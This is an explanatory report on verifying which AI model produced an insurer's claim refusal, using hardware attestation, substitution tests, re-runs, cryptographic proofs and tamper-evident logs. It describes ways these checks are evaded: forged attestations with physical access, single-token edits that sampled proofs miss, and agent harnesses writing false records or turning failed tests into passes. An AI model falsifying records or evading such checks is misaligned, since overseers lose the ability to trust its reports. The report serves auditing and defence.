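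The auditor needs to check the input with particular care because the insurer's software prepares it. The certificate covers what reached the model, which may differ from what the homeowner sent. If the software dropped the plumber's invoice, the certificate would accurately record an incomplete file. The auditor can detect this by hashing the documents the homeowner says she sent and comparing the hashes with the certificate or the log, as long as one of them covers each document separately.

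AEX, Guan's protocol for signing answers, deals with some of these changes. When a trusted intermediary rewrites a request, for example by adding standard instructions, it signs a receipt that links the hash of the old request to the hash of the new one. The customer can also bind particular fields of the request, including empty ones, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. When an answer arrives in pieces, each piece's hash feeds into the next, so a missing or reordered piece changes the final hash. AEX doesn't identify the weights, so it would have to work alongside an attestation from the TEE.

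### What providers offer

Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, rated 20 ways of governing AI systems in use. The ratings rest on documents from four providers, dated 22 May 2026. For running models in attested TEEs, the documents showed the following:

| Provider | What it documented | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Confidential virtual machines and an attestation service | Attested answers from Gemini or partner models through its model service |
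| Amazon Web Services | Isolated environments on ordinary processors | The same protection in Bedrock, its model service |
| Anthropic | Nothing on confidential inference | – |
| OpenAI | Nothing on confidential inference | – |

NVIDIA had documented confidential computing for its H100 and B200 GPUs, but none of the four providers made it available to customers of their model services. Ansari rates this mechanism "near-term", or roughly two to three years away, and attributes the delay more to the providers' product decisions than to missing technology. None of the four sold a certificate for each output, which Ansari puts roughly five to ten years away.

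Anthropic and Google sign some of the reasoning their models produce before answering. The signature lets each company's system recognise that reasoning when a customer sends it back, but it doesn't give an auditor a certificate for the final answer.

The survey already looks slightly out of date. On 16 September, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own installation. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves its models, so independent auditors can check that it doesn't leak data. On 25 November, OpenAI announced a test of "Private Inference" with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that Private Inference keeps prompts and answers encrypted inside attested hardware.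 The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), reports that it was still an alpha product with no published price.

The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems. Their main purpose is to keep users' data from the company that hosts the model. An auditor instead wants proof of which model produced an answer, and a service can offer strong privacy without recording the model's hash. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) says that users currently can't check that an answer came from the model the developer names, and proposes cryptographic proofs as a remedy.

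If the insurer used a large provider's ordinary service in March, the auditor will probably find no attestation for the decision to refuse the homeowner. An insurer that wants attestations for future decisions could run a model with published weights in a confidential virtual machine, or use one of the smaller providers that offer them. It would have to test the new model's accuracy from scratch, and the model might make more mistakes than the old one.

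### What it costs in speed

Lost speed is no longer a good reason to go without hardware protection. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server, with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and switched only the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With well-configured software, a model on a single GPU lost less than 1%.

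Standard software without the right settings lost 30–40% of its performance. With protection on, every command from the processor to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of generating text, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded the commands once and sent them as a single package, each step took only 1.04 times as long. Training on eight GPUs had a higher overhead, 10–13%, because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data.

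Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if protection appears to slow models only a little. But they compare like with like, and they report a mistake of their own. An early run suggested a 16% loss on a task where the real figure was 2%, because they hadn't restarted the server between tests. They didn't measure how long attestation itself takes. *OpenPcc* measured the checks it adds to each request, on a much smaller model, and found they took a single-digit percentage of the GPU's computing time.

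### What the auditor still has to trust

Sokolov writes that hardware attestation changes whom an auditor has to trust but doesn't remove the need for trust. The auditor no longer has to take the insurer's word for which model ran, but now has to rely on several other parties.

Relying on an attestation means trusting the chip's manufacturer. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the manufacturer knows either the key that signs the reports or the secret from which the chip derives it. A dishonest manufacturer, or anyone who stole its secrets, could presumably produce false attestations. A flaw in the manufacturer's firmware could also let a machine misreport its state. Manufacturers have little reason to help an insurer refuse a $4,800 claim, but they aren't always separate from the operator. The Trusted Computing Group points out that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips,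 so one company may own the server, sign its certificates and have an interest in the result.

If the model provider runs the verifier, the auditor gets an "Attested" message and has to take the provider's word for it. The auditor should instead get the attestation quote and check it with independent software. A failed check needs investigation before anyone alleges fraud. The Trusted Computing Group warns that attestation on large AI systems has to become very reliable before operators can safely act on every failure, since one false signal could lead them to reject hardware worth millions.

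For a closed model, the provider supplies the reference value, which is the approved hash of the model file. A match shows that the server loaded the file the provider identifies as that model, but not that the insurer tested the same file. To make that checkable, the insurer has to record the model's hash when it measures accuracy, ideally through an attestation of the test itself. The auditor can then compare that hash with the one in the homeowner's quote.

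Software with a matching hash can still be flawed. The Trusted Computing Group says that a software hash is meaningful only when linked to something real, such as an audit of the code. Miller reports two incidents at providers that rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs). At Phala, a breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. At NEAR AI, a flaw in the software inside the TEE let an attacker run malicious code in November 2026. Volunteer reviewers had noticed part of the problem in August but missed the steps that the attacker used. A measurement taken when the software loaded would have been the same before and after the attack.

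Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025. Four volunteer reviews, including his own, missed a flaw in the encryption offered by another provider, Venice. An auditor who accepts a hash because "the code is public" may be relying on code that nobody has properly reviewed.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Finally, whoever has physical custody of a server may be able to forge its attestations. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that a person with physical access could defeat a server's protection with equipment costing under $1,000. An earlier estimate for similar equipment was around $170,000. The researchers obtained the attestation keys from Intel machines whose status was fully up to date and trusted, then used them to forge attestations that passed verification. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running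 work on an unprotected GPU, by presenting a different computer's report as their own. AMD's technology was vulnerable too.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope. Their server TEEs are for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep intruders away from the machines. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers' protection may be enough for a hospital that trusts its cloud company, but excluding physical attacks removes much of the value of attestation when the operator is the one being audited. An outside attacker has to get into the building and take control of the server's operating system, while the operator already has access to both.

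In the burst-pipe case, how much this matters depends on where the server is. If the insurer rents a model that runs in a large cloud company's data centre, nobody at the insurer can touch the server. The model provider might be able to if it runs its own data centre, and it could save money by substituting a cheaper model. The risk is highest if the insurer runs the model on a server in its own office, because it could then forge an attestation for any refusal and the auditor's checks would all pass. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable, state-level operator. TEE.fail shows that an operator with physical access to the machine can defeat hardware attestation on a hobbyist's budget.

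A technical fix isn't close. The weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory, and according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't repair current chips with an update. Sakurai adds that an older consumer design resisted such attacks, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

Most of the proposed remedies therefore try to prove who has custody of the machine:

- AMD can issue a special signing key to a registered cloud company, so that an attestation also shows which company's machine it came from.
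- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its machines, but they work only with Intel's TEEs.
- Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, uses the same idea for Intel, AMD and Arm chips. The check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines, and the Arm test used an emulator.
- Data Center Execution Assurance relies on an additional security chip or a virtual version of one, which takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its statement.

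With TEE Anchor, the verifier compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the owner's certificate. Someone who steals a key from a machine at home can't use it to impersonate a machine in the data centre, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the original chip.

These certificates help only if the organisation that signs them is trustworthy. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If the insurer certifies a server on its own premises, the auditor learns nothing about whether anyone tampered with it. The certificate has to come from a company with no stake in the claim, and the auditor may want evidence about that company's locks, cameras and staff, including who can enter the server room.

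### A valid attestation of a wrong answer

Suppose none of this goes wrong. The server is in a guarded data centre owned by an unrelated company, reviewers have read the software, and the quote covers the homeowner's complete file, the declared model and the refusal. An outside party has held a copy since March. The verifier reports that everything matches.

The refusal is still wrong, and the procedure could not have caught the mistake because no step involved reading the policy. Guan says that AEX doesn't try to prove "model truthfulness or factual correctness". Better hardware wouldn't remove this limit, because the chip signs the hash of an answer whether the answer is right or wrong.

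If two runs on the homeowner's file gave opposite decisions, both could carry valid attestations, and they can't both be right about the pipe.

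## Checking the computation by re-running or proving it

A decision made through a large provider's ordinary service usually comes with no attestation, and the auditor may not trust an attestation from a server that the operator kept in its own office. To check without trusted hardware whether the declared model refused the homeowner's claim, the auditor can test whether the service's answers look like that model's, repeat the computation, or ask for a mathematical proof of it.

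### Testing a service from its answers

Suppose the insurer pays for a model with published weights, and the provider secretly answers one request in ten with a cheaper model. The auditor can't detect this from any single answer, so they have to test a few hundred.

Honest providers run the same model in different ways, which makes this harder. They choose their own temperature, penalise repeated words or add instructions, usually without documenting it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for such differences as follows:

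1. Send 200 prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Run each answer through the declared model and compute *z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²). Here *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t*, meaning minus the logarithm of its probability. *H*ₜ is the average surprise the model would expect there from its own choices, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance.
3. Find the temperature at which the *z* scores add up to about zero. This removes shifts that affect every answer, as a provider's settings tend to.
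4. Count the answers that still have a *z* above 3, and flag the service if there are too many.

If the expected total surprise under the model is 20, with a standard deviation of 4, an answer with a total surprise of 34 has a *z* of 3.5 and counts toward the limit. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the declared models under 16 to 19 honest settings. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 such answers in 200.

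The test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and answer length. It detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer, almost every time. One audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

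The test did worst on the substitution that probably matters most to the insurer, an older version of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of short answers, the test caught it 33% of the time. On long answers from the developer's own platform, it caught the older version at most 7% of the time, even when 25% of answers were substituted. The experiments didn't go above 25%, so they don't cover a provider that moves every customer to an older version. Services that used weights compressed to 4 bits also passed on short answers. But the test flagged a service that openly added its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones, so a flag isn't proof of fraud.

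Other tests compare the service's answers with fresh answers from the declared model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the service among answers that the auditor generates locally. If both come from the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread. Mei and colleagues adapted this test and another to tolerate the same honest settings as their own test, and neither detected a 10% substitution in short answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that token probabilities give stronger evidence than text, but most providers don't return them.

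An auditor who doesn't have the model's weights can compare the service with others that sell the same model. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the largest spread within one model. The question that separated the models best was "Who wrote 'Romeo and Juliet'?", though presumably they all named Shakespeare and only phrased it differently. The method assumes most services are honest, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test a service that cheats only some of the time.

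All these tests assess a service over many answers. If the auditor sends prompts in November, the results describe only how the service behaved in November. The auditor could instead apply Mei's test to letters from March, but would have to rely on the insurer's AI team to supply them.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Re-running the homeowner's case gives more direct evidence about her refusal. The auditor runs the declared model on her file with the same settings and random seed, and checks whether it produces the same letter.

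With exact arithmetic they always would. But computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. He's experiment with the Feynman prompt showed that the order can depend on how busy the server is. It also depends on the software and on the type and number of GPUs. A "mixture of experts" model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Because each sub-network has limited capacity, other customers' requests can also affect which ones a token reaches.

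A tiny difference can grow because the model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token near the start of a letter can change everything after it. To avoid this, the auditor gives the model the file and the original letter together instead of generating a new letter, and checks which token the model would have picked at each position, given the words actually written before it. A mismatch at one position then doesn't affect the others. This is also often three to five times as fast as generating the letter, because the model processes all positions at once.

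### Comparing tokens under the same seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this idea. Much of the software that serves models picks the next token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can reproduce those random numbers.

Suppose the auditor computes a score of 2.0 for "covered" and 1.5 for "not", and the seed gives them 0.2 and 0.9. At temperature 1 the totals are 2.2 and 2.4, so the word in the letter should be "not". The gap for that position is 0 if the word is "not" and 0.2 if it is "covered". Rounding changes the scores very little, so an honest server's token should differ from the auditor's only when two totals nearly tie. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens from honest servers matched the auditor's.

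To set a tolerance, the auditor collects text from honest runs on several kinds of hardware, averages the gaps over batches of tokens, and picks a threshold that only about 1% of honest batches exceed. Allowing more kinds of hardware raises the threshold, which lets a dishonest provider deviate further without being caught.

The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The AUROC here is the probability that a batch from an altered set-up has a larger average gap than an honest batch.

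| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a different seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed the stored context to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

An auditor who might accuse somebody of fraud needs few false alarms, and the results are weaker under that condition. With 1,000 tokens, the AUROC for the compressed context falls from 0.979 to 0.718 when only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms count. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change, including the temperature. A refusal letter might have 300 tokens, which is enough to detect 4-bit weights fairly reliably but not the subtler changes. Karvonen and colleagues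 only tested changes to the declared model, and a different model should be easier to detect.

If the insurer runs its model at temperature 0, as its accuracy claim states, the auditor doesn't need a seed and only has to check that each token was the model's top choice. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and Silicon Flow looked close to what they advertised, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A large gap therefore shows that the set-up differs from the declared one, but finding out how it differs takes further investigation.

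If checks cover only temperature 0, a provider could run the right model at that setting and a worse one for customers who use other settings.

### Fingerprints of the internal state

Comparing tokens is a crude check because a compressed model usually picks the same ones as the original. Activations, the numbers the model computes internally, differ even when the tokens match. In TOPLOC, a method from 2025, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and sends them in compact form with the text. The auditor runs the model over the same text and compares the activations with the provider's. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC misses small changes to a model, such as compression, because it uses a single threshold for all models.

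Activation-DiFR multiplies the activations by a random matrix that the provider and auditor share, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful. The score is the distance between the provider's reduced numbers and the auditor's. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999, compared with about 300 for the token test. In the hardest setting, detecting the compressed context with an AUROC of 0.999 took 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

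But a fingerprint doesn't show that the model wrote the text. Somebody could type a refusal by hand, run the declared model over it and record genuine activations. This wouldn't save a provider money, because it would still have to run the expensive model. It would help an insurer that runs its own model and wants a particular refusal, so for a disputed decision the auditor should also insist on the token test.

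Re-running and fingerprinting both require the auditor to have the weights and a GPU that can hold them. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the GPU. The provider commits to the activations in every layer, and the auditor asks the provider to open selected activations. On LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's time. Baser and colleagues note that the commitment checks don't establish where an output came from.

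### Proving the computation without showing the model

The provider of a closed model won't hand over its weights, but it can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Here the statement is that a model the provider committed to earlier produced this answer. The commitment works like a hash of the weights with random data mixed in, so the provider can't change the model later and nobody can work out the weights from it.

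These proofs have been very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM on Llama-2-7B at 388 seconds to make one proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds with the paper's own protocol, but that protocol replaces the cryptographic guarantee with an assumption that different models' internal values can be told apart. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found zkLLM about a hundred times slower than having a trusted processor check an ordinary GPU's work. FlashProve, an open-source system from 2026, reportedly takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as the server needs to read the text once.

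According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), these systems also prove a different computation from the one the server ran. They convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, but servers use rounded decimals. On long texts the two versions' results diverge, and then an honest provider can't prove what it actually did.

FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, proves the arithmetic that ran:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule.
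2. The server answers normally while software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation.
3. The provider commits to this record and to the answer.
4. A random process picks some of the blocks and some of the generated tokens.
5. The provider proves that each chosen block gives the recorded output for the recorded input, within a rounding tolerance, and that each chosen token follows the sampling rule.
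6. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

Each block starts from its own recorded input, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next. In tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million honest blocks fell outside the tolerance.

### Why 105 checks

If a share *s* of the computation is bad, a random check misses the bad part with probability 1 − *s*, and *k* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. The probability that at least one check finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. For example, if half of the computation is bad, ten checks catch it 99.9% of the time.

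FlashProve-Next needs many more than ten because the provider can try again. In the standard mode no outsider picks the blocks. The provider's software derives the choice from a hash of everything it committed to, so a cheat can change some random data, get a new choice, and repeat until no check lands on a bad block. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and requires the chance that any of them succeeds to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰. Half of that is set aside for other ways the proof could fail, which leaves 2⁻⁴¹:

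2⁶⁴ × (1 − *s*)^*k* ≤ 2⁻⁴¹

With *s* = 0.5 this becomes 2^(64 − *k*) ≤ 2⁻⁴¹, so *k* must be at least 105. Each of the three pools (the computation for reading the input, the computation for generating text, and the generated tokens) needs 105 checks, for a total of 315.

The guarantee covers only a provider that gets at least half of some pool wrong. Song writes that a provider who skips just under half of the computation, or replaces just under half of the tokens, could "still be accepted". By the paper's formula this is extremely unlikely, because one bad block among those checked is enough for rejection. Cheating on a smaller share is more likely to succeed. If 10% of a pool is bad, about one attempt in 64,000 is accepted, and a patient provider could make that many. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 extends the guarantee to this case, but it takes 691 checks per pool and about 6.6 times the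 work.

Changing a single word without being caught is easier still. If somebody alters one token in a 300-token letter, 105 checks miss it about 70% of the time (0.9967 to the power of 105), and that token could be the "not" in "not covered". Song excludes such tampering from the system's protections because it saves no computation. That makes sense if the concern is a provider cutting costs, but it is much less reassuring if the insurer runs the model itself.

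### What a proof costs now

| Model | Weights | Checks | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 315 | 3,878 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, faster GPU | 0.6 billion | 153 | 570 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B, faster GPU | 4 billion | 6 | 273 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The 315-check proof covered 152 tokens, which the model had processed in under 4 seconds. The 153-check version is faster partly because it gives a weaker guarantee. An outside party supplies the random choice after the provider has committed, and Song assumes at most 2³⁰ attempts and accepts a failure chance of 2⁻²⁰. The 153-check version still took about 103 times as long as producing the answer, so checking random blocks hasn't yet made proofs clearly faster than FlashProve's, although the two comparisons use different baselines. The six checks on the 4-billion-weight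 model are a development test and fall far short of the stated security level.

Proving every step of a model's computation has become much faster, at least when the proof doesn't have to keep the weights secret. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token on a 32-billion-weight model, or roughly 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. zkLLM took at least 40 times as long per weight and token, partly because it ran on an older GPU. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so a company with secret weights couldn't safely publish the proofs.

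Song suggests that providers commit to every answer and prove about 1% of them. That could work well for an auditor, who might pick the sample and include the homeowner's refusal in it. But the provider would need to have published its commitment and kept the records since March.

### Which method suits a closed model

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Whom the auditor trusts | Works for a closed model? |
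|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | Weights, about 200 answers | Under $0.16 and a few GPU minutes | Whoever supplied the answers, if they are old | No |
| Comparison with other services | Repeated answers from several sellers | Hundreds of requests per service | Most of the sellers | Yes, if others sell it |
| Re-run under the same seed | Weights, full input, settings, seed | One pass over the text | Whoever recorded the input and seed | Only inside the provider |
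| Activation fingerprints | Weights, full input, recorded fingerprints | One pass, plus a few bytes per token | Whoever recorded the input | Only inside the provider |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and an earlier commitment | From minutes to over an hour on small models | The cryptography and the software that checks it | Yes, but not yet at full size |

If the insurer used a closed commercial model, an outside auditor can do little more today than compare answers from the insurer's service with answers from the provider's own. This might expose a reseller that swaps models, but not a provider that does so, because both sets of answers would then come from the provider.

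The most practical improvement is probably to give a reviewer staff-like access, so that they can re-run the disputed refusal on the provider's own hardware and report only the result. Karvonen's test would then be at its most sensitive, and the weights would stay with the provider. But even full access to the model is of little use unless the insurer has kept the exact input, the settings and (above temperature 0) the seed. These records take up almost no space.

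### An exact match can repeat a mistake

Suppose the auditor gets everything needed for the re-run, and all 300 tokens of the refusal match. This is strong evidence that the declared model wrote the letter, but not that the policy excludes the burst pipe. With the same file, weights and random numbers, the model will apply the flood exclusion to the pipe again, even if that was a mistake. A re-run that approved the claim would count as a failed match.

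A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit. It shows that the model did its arithmetic as declared, and a model can misread a policy without a single error in its arithmetic. (A computer-checked proof of a theorem is different, because it concerns the content of the answer.)

A failed match also doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. The provider may have used a compressed model that read the policy correctly. The insurer would then have a false statement on record about its system, but the homeowner might still have no claim.

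## Testing a log for alterations and omissions

To re-run the homeowner's case, the auditor has to take her file, the settings and the original letter from the insurer's log. If someone has edited the log, the re-run tests the wrong case, and if someone has left her entry out, the auditor has nothing to re-run. Edits are fairly easy to detect, but detecting an omission usually requires a second record.

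### What each entry should contain

For each decision, the log should contain:

- the full input, including hidden instructions and every document the software retrieved, as the model received it
- the version of the model and of the prompt
- the settings, including any random seed
- the complete output and the raw confidence score
- every change a person made afterwards, with that person's name
- the time of each step
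- the final effect, such as a letter or a payment, with the reference number that the mail system or bank gave it

A link to a retrieved document isn't enough, because the insurer may have revised its claims rules by November. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose storing the retrieved text and using that copy in any re-run. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), guidance on audit records also stresses writing each record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end.

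The log needs a separate field for the final effect because a recorded decision may never take effect. An entry of "refused", for example, doesn't show that the homeowner got a letter. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested software that approves or blocks the actions of AI agents and logs each decision before releasing it. Shaw crashed, froze or slowed parts of the system during 155,946 requests. The log contained 4,548 decisions that arrived too late to use and 287 that never arrived.

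### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The usual protection against edits is a hash chain, in which each hash covers both an entry and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by entry *i*)

The first entry uses a fixed starting value as *h*₀. Here are three entries from the insurer's log, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Contents | What the hash covers | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
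| 1 | Case 311: covered, pay $1,200 | Starting value and entry 1 | 4c1e |
| 2 | Case 312 (the homeowner): not covered, flood exclusion | 4c1e and entry 2 | b07a |
| 3 | Case 313: covered, pay $650 | b07a and entry 3 | 92d5 |

Suppose the homeowner complains. An employee realises that the flood exclusion doesn't apply to pipes and changes the reason in entry 2 to "gradual seepage". The entry's hash is now, say, e3f8, which doesn't match the b07a in the log. If the employee replaces b07a with e3f8, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

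Anyone who controls the log can easily rewrite the chain, because computing a hash takes no secret key and the rewritten chain passes every check. Rewriting only becomes hard to hide when an outside party holds a recent hash, called a checkpoint. If the regulator received 92d5 that evening, any later change to the three entries would produce a different final hash. A checkpoint doesn't protect entries written after it. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred entries at a time had no checkpoint yet, so a dishonest administrator could have deleted the newest ones unnoticed.

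The insurer can also sign its entries, which stops anyone without the key from rewriting them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks signed logs as the strongest of four levels, above hash chains, append-only storage and no protection. Only two of the approaches it surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. But if the insurer holds the signing key, it can rewrite the chain and sign it again, so it still needs an outside checkpoint. (Keeping the key in attested hardware makes this harder.)

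A public transparency log lets everyone keep a copy of the checkpoint. It arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the log supplies about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree (2²⁰ is about a million). Anyone can combine these with the entry's hash and compare the result with the root. Independent witnesses can sign each new root, which stops the log's operator from quietly replacing it.

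The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* explains that anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for an entry can later demand proof that the log contains it. Failure to supply that proof is evidence against the log. If refusal letters came with such timestamps, the homeowner could demand the proof herself.

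### Why a valid log can be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were written. It is complete if it contains every event that should be in it. Hashes and signatures can't establish completeness, because an event that nobody recorded has no hash to check.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this by comparing two possible histories. For the insurer, the argument goes like this:

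1. In one history, the system makes two refusals in March, both correct, and logs both.
2. In the other, it also makes a third, wrongful refusal, which the insurer leaves out of the log. The log contains the same two entries, with the same hashes, signatures and checkpoints.
3. Any rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both histories.
4. "Every refusal was correct" is true in the first history and false in the second, so either definite verdict would be wrong in one of them.

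The only safe verdict is "undecidable". An outside checkpoint doesn't help, because it covers the same incomplete list.

In the paper's email example, the agent's log has valid hashes and signatures and records three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, its log entry may have gone missing, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues treat the fourth email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

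Log entries often go missing by accident. Shaw ran a version of the system that confirmed each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed its database five times. Seven decisions that users had already received disappeared from the log, but every hash chain passed its checks. When the system saved each entry before releasing the decision, none disappeared in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault. Saving first limited one customer to about 58 decisions per second on a laptop, which should be plenty for an insurer.

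Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes that witnesses outside the AI agent assign a number to every event on each channel they monitor, so that a missing event leaves a gap in the sequence. This doesn't cover channels that nobody monitors. It also fails if the insurer can renumber the entries, so it's a good idea for the claims department to assign the number when a case arrives.

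### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first published in September, tests whether readers can tell when an AI agent's record is wrong. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the only record. In the main test, five harnesses each ran fourteen programming tasks twice. Three AI models and a group of human volunteers then read the records, along with the failing test's output and the final code changes.

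The models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. Five people, deciding by majority, named it in 11 of 14 tasks.

Dai and colleagues then carefully altered one place in each of 115 records by removing, changing or inventing something. Readers saw either the altered record or the original, never both:

| Reader | Called altered records altered | Called originals altered |
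|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, partly because it flagged so many records, including genuine ones. Claude was the best at distinguishing altered records from genuine ones, but it missed half the alterations, and larger changes were no easier for it to detect. Omissions were harder to detect than alterations. When asked directly, DeepSeek called 8 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it also called 11 of 14 faithful records unfaithful.

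Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and made the harness write 28 false records. All 28 passed the chain's checks. They also kept a ledger, outside the harness, of every message to and from the model and every process that ran. Comparing the records with this ledger showed that all 28 were false.

The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations in records from runs with a different model. It found 64 of 66 in a further set, whose rules were fixed before the runs, and its check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. But the comparison needs tuning, since it flagged 37 unaltered records under the exemptions chosen in advance for the set of 115, mostly because of one harmless feature of the record formats.

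The ledger also revealed unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls that the model had made.

A second record can also be false. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the ledger's copy of the model's messages also showed a pass. The ledger's list of processes still revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. An operator could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger.

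These were all programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the percentages may not apply to insurance. But a reader of the insurer's log also has nothing to compare it with. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by that software, and the other thirteen kept no such log.

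### Matching the log with an independent record

The auditor can apply the same idea to the insurer's refusals:

1. Find a record that the AI team doesn't write and that every refusal should reach, such as the mail system's list of letters.
2. Match the two records by case number, using each entry only once.
3. List the letters with no log entry and the log entries with no letter.
4. Look for an explanation of each in a third record. If that record is missing, report the item as undecidable.

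Suppose the mail system sent 214 refusal letters in March and the AI team's log contains 209 refusals. The totals differ by 5, but matching the records by case number reveals 9 letters with no log entry and 4 log entries with no letter. Adjusters may have written some of the 9 letters without using the AI, or entries may be missing from the log. The 4 entries may be refusals that an adjuster overturned, in which case the log should include the adjuster's name.

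A check should match each entry only once, because a forger can copy genuine text. When Dai and colleagues asked a model to add fabrications to records without being detected, all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence got past the original check. Allowing each sentence in the ledger to match only once fixed this.

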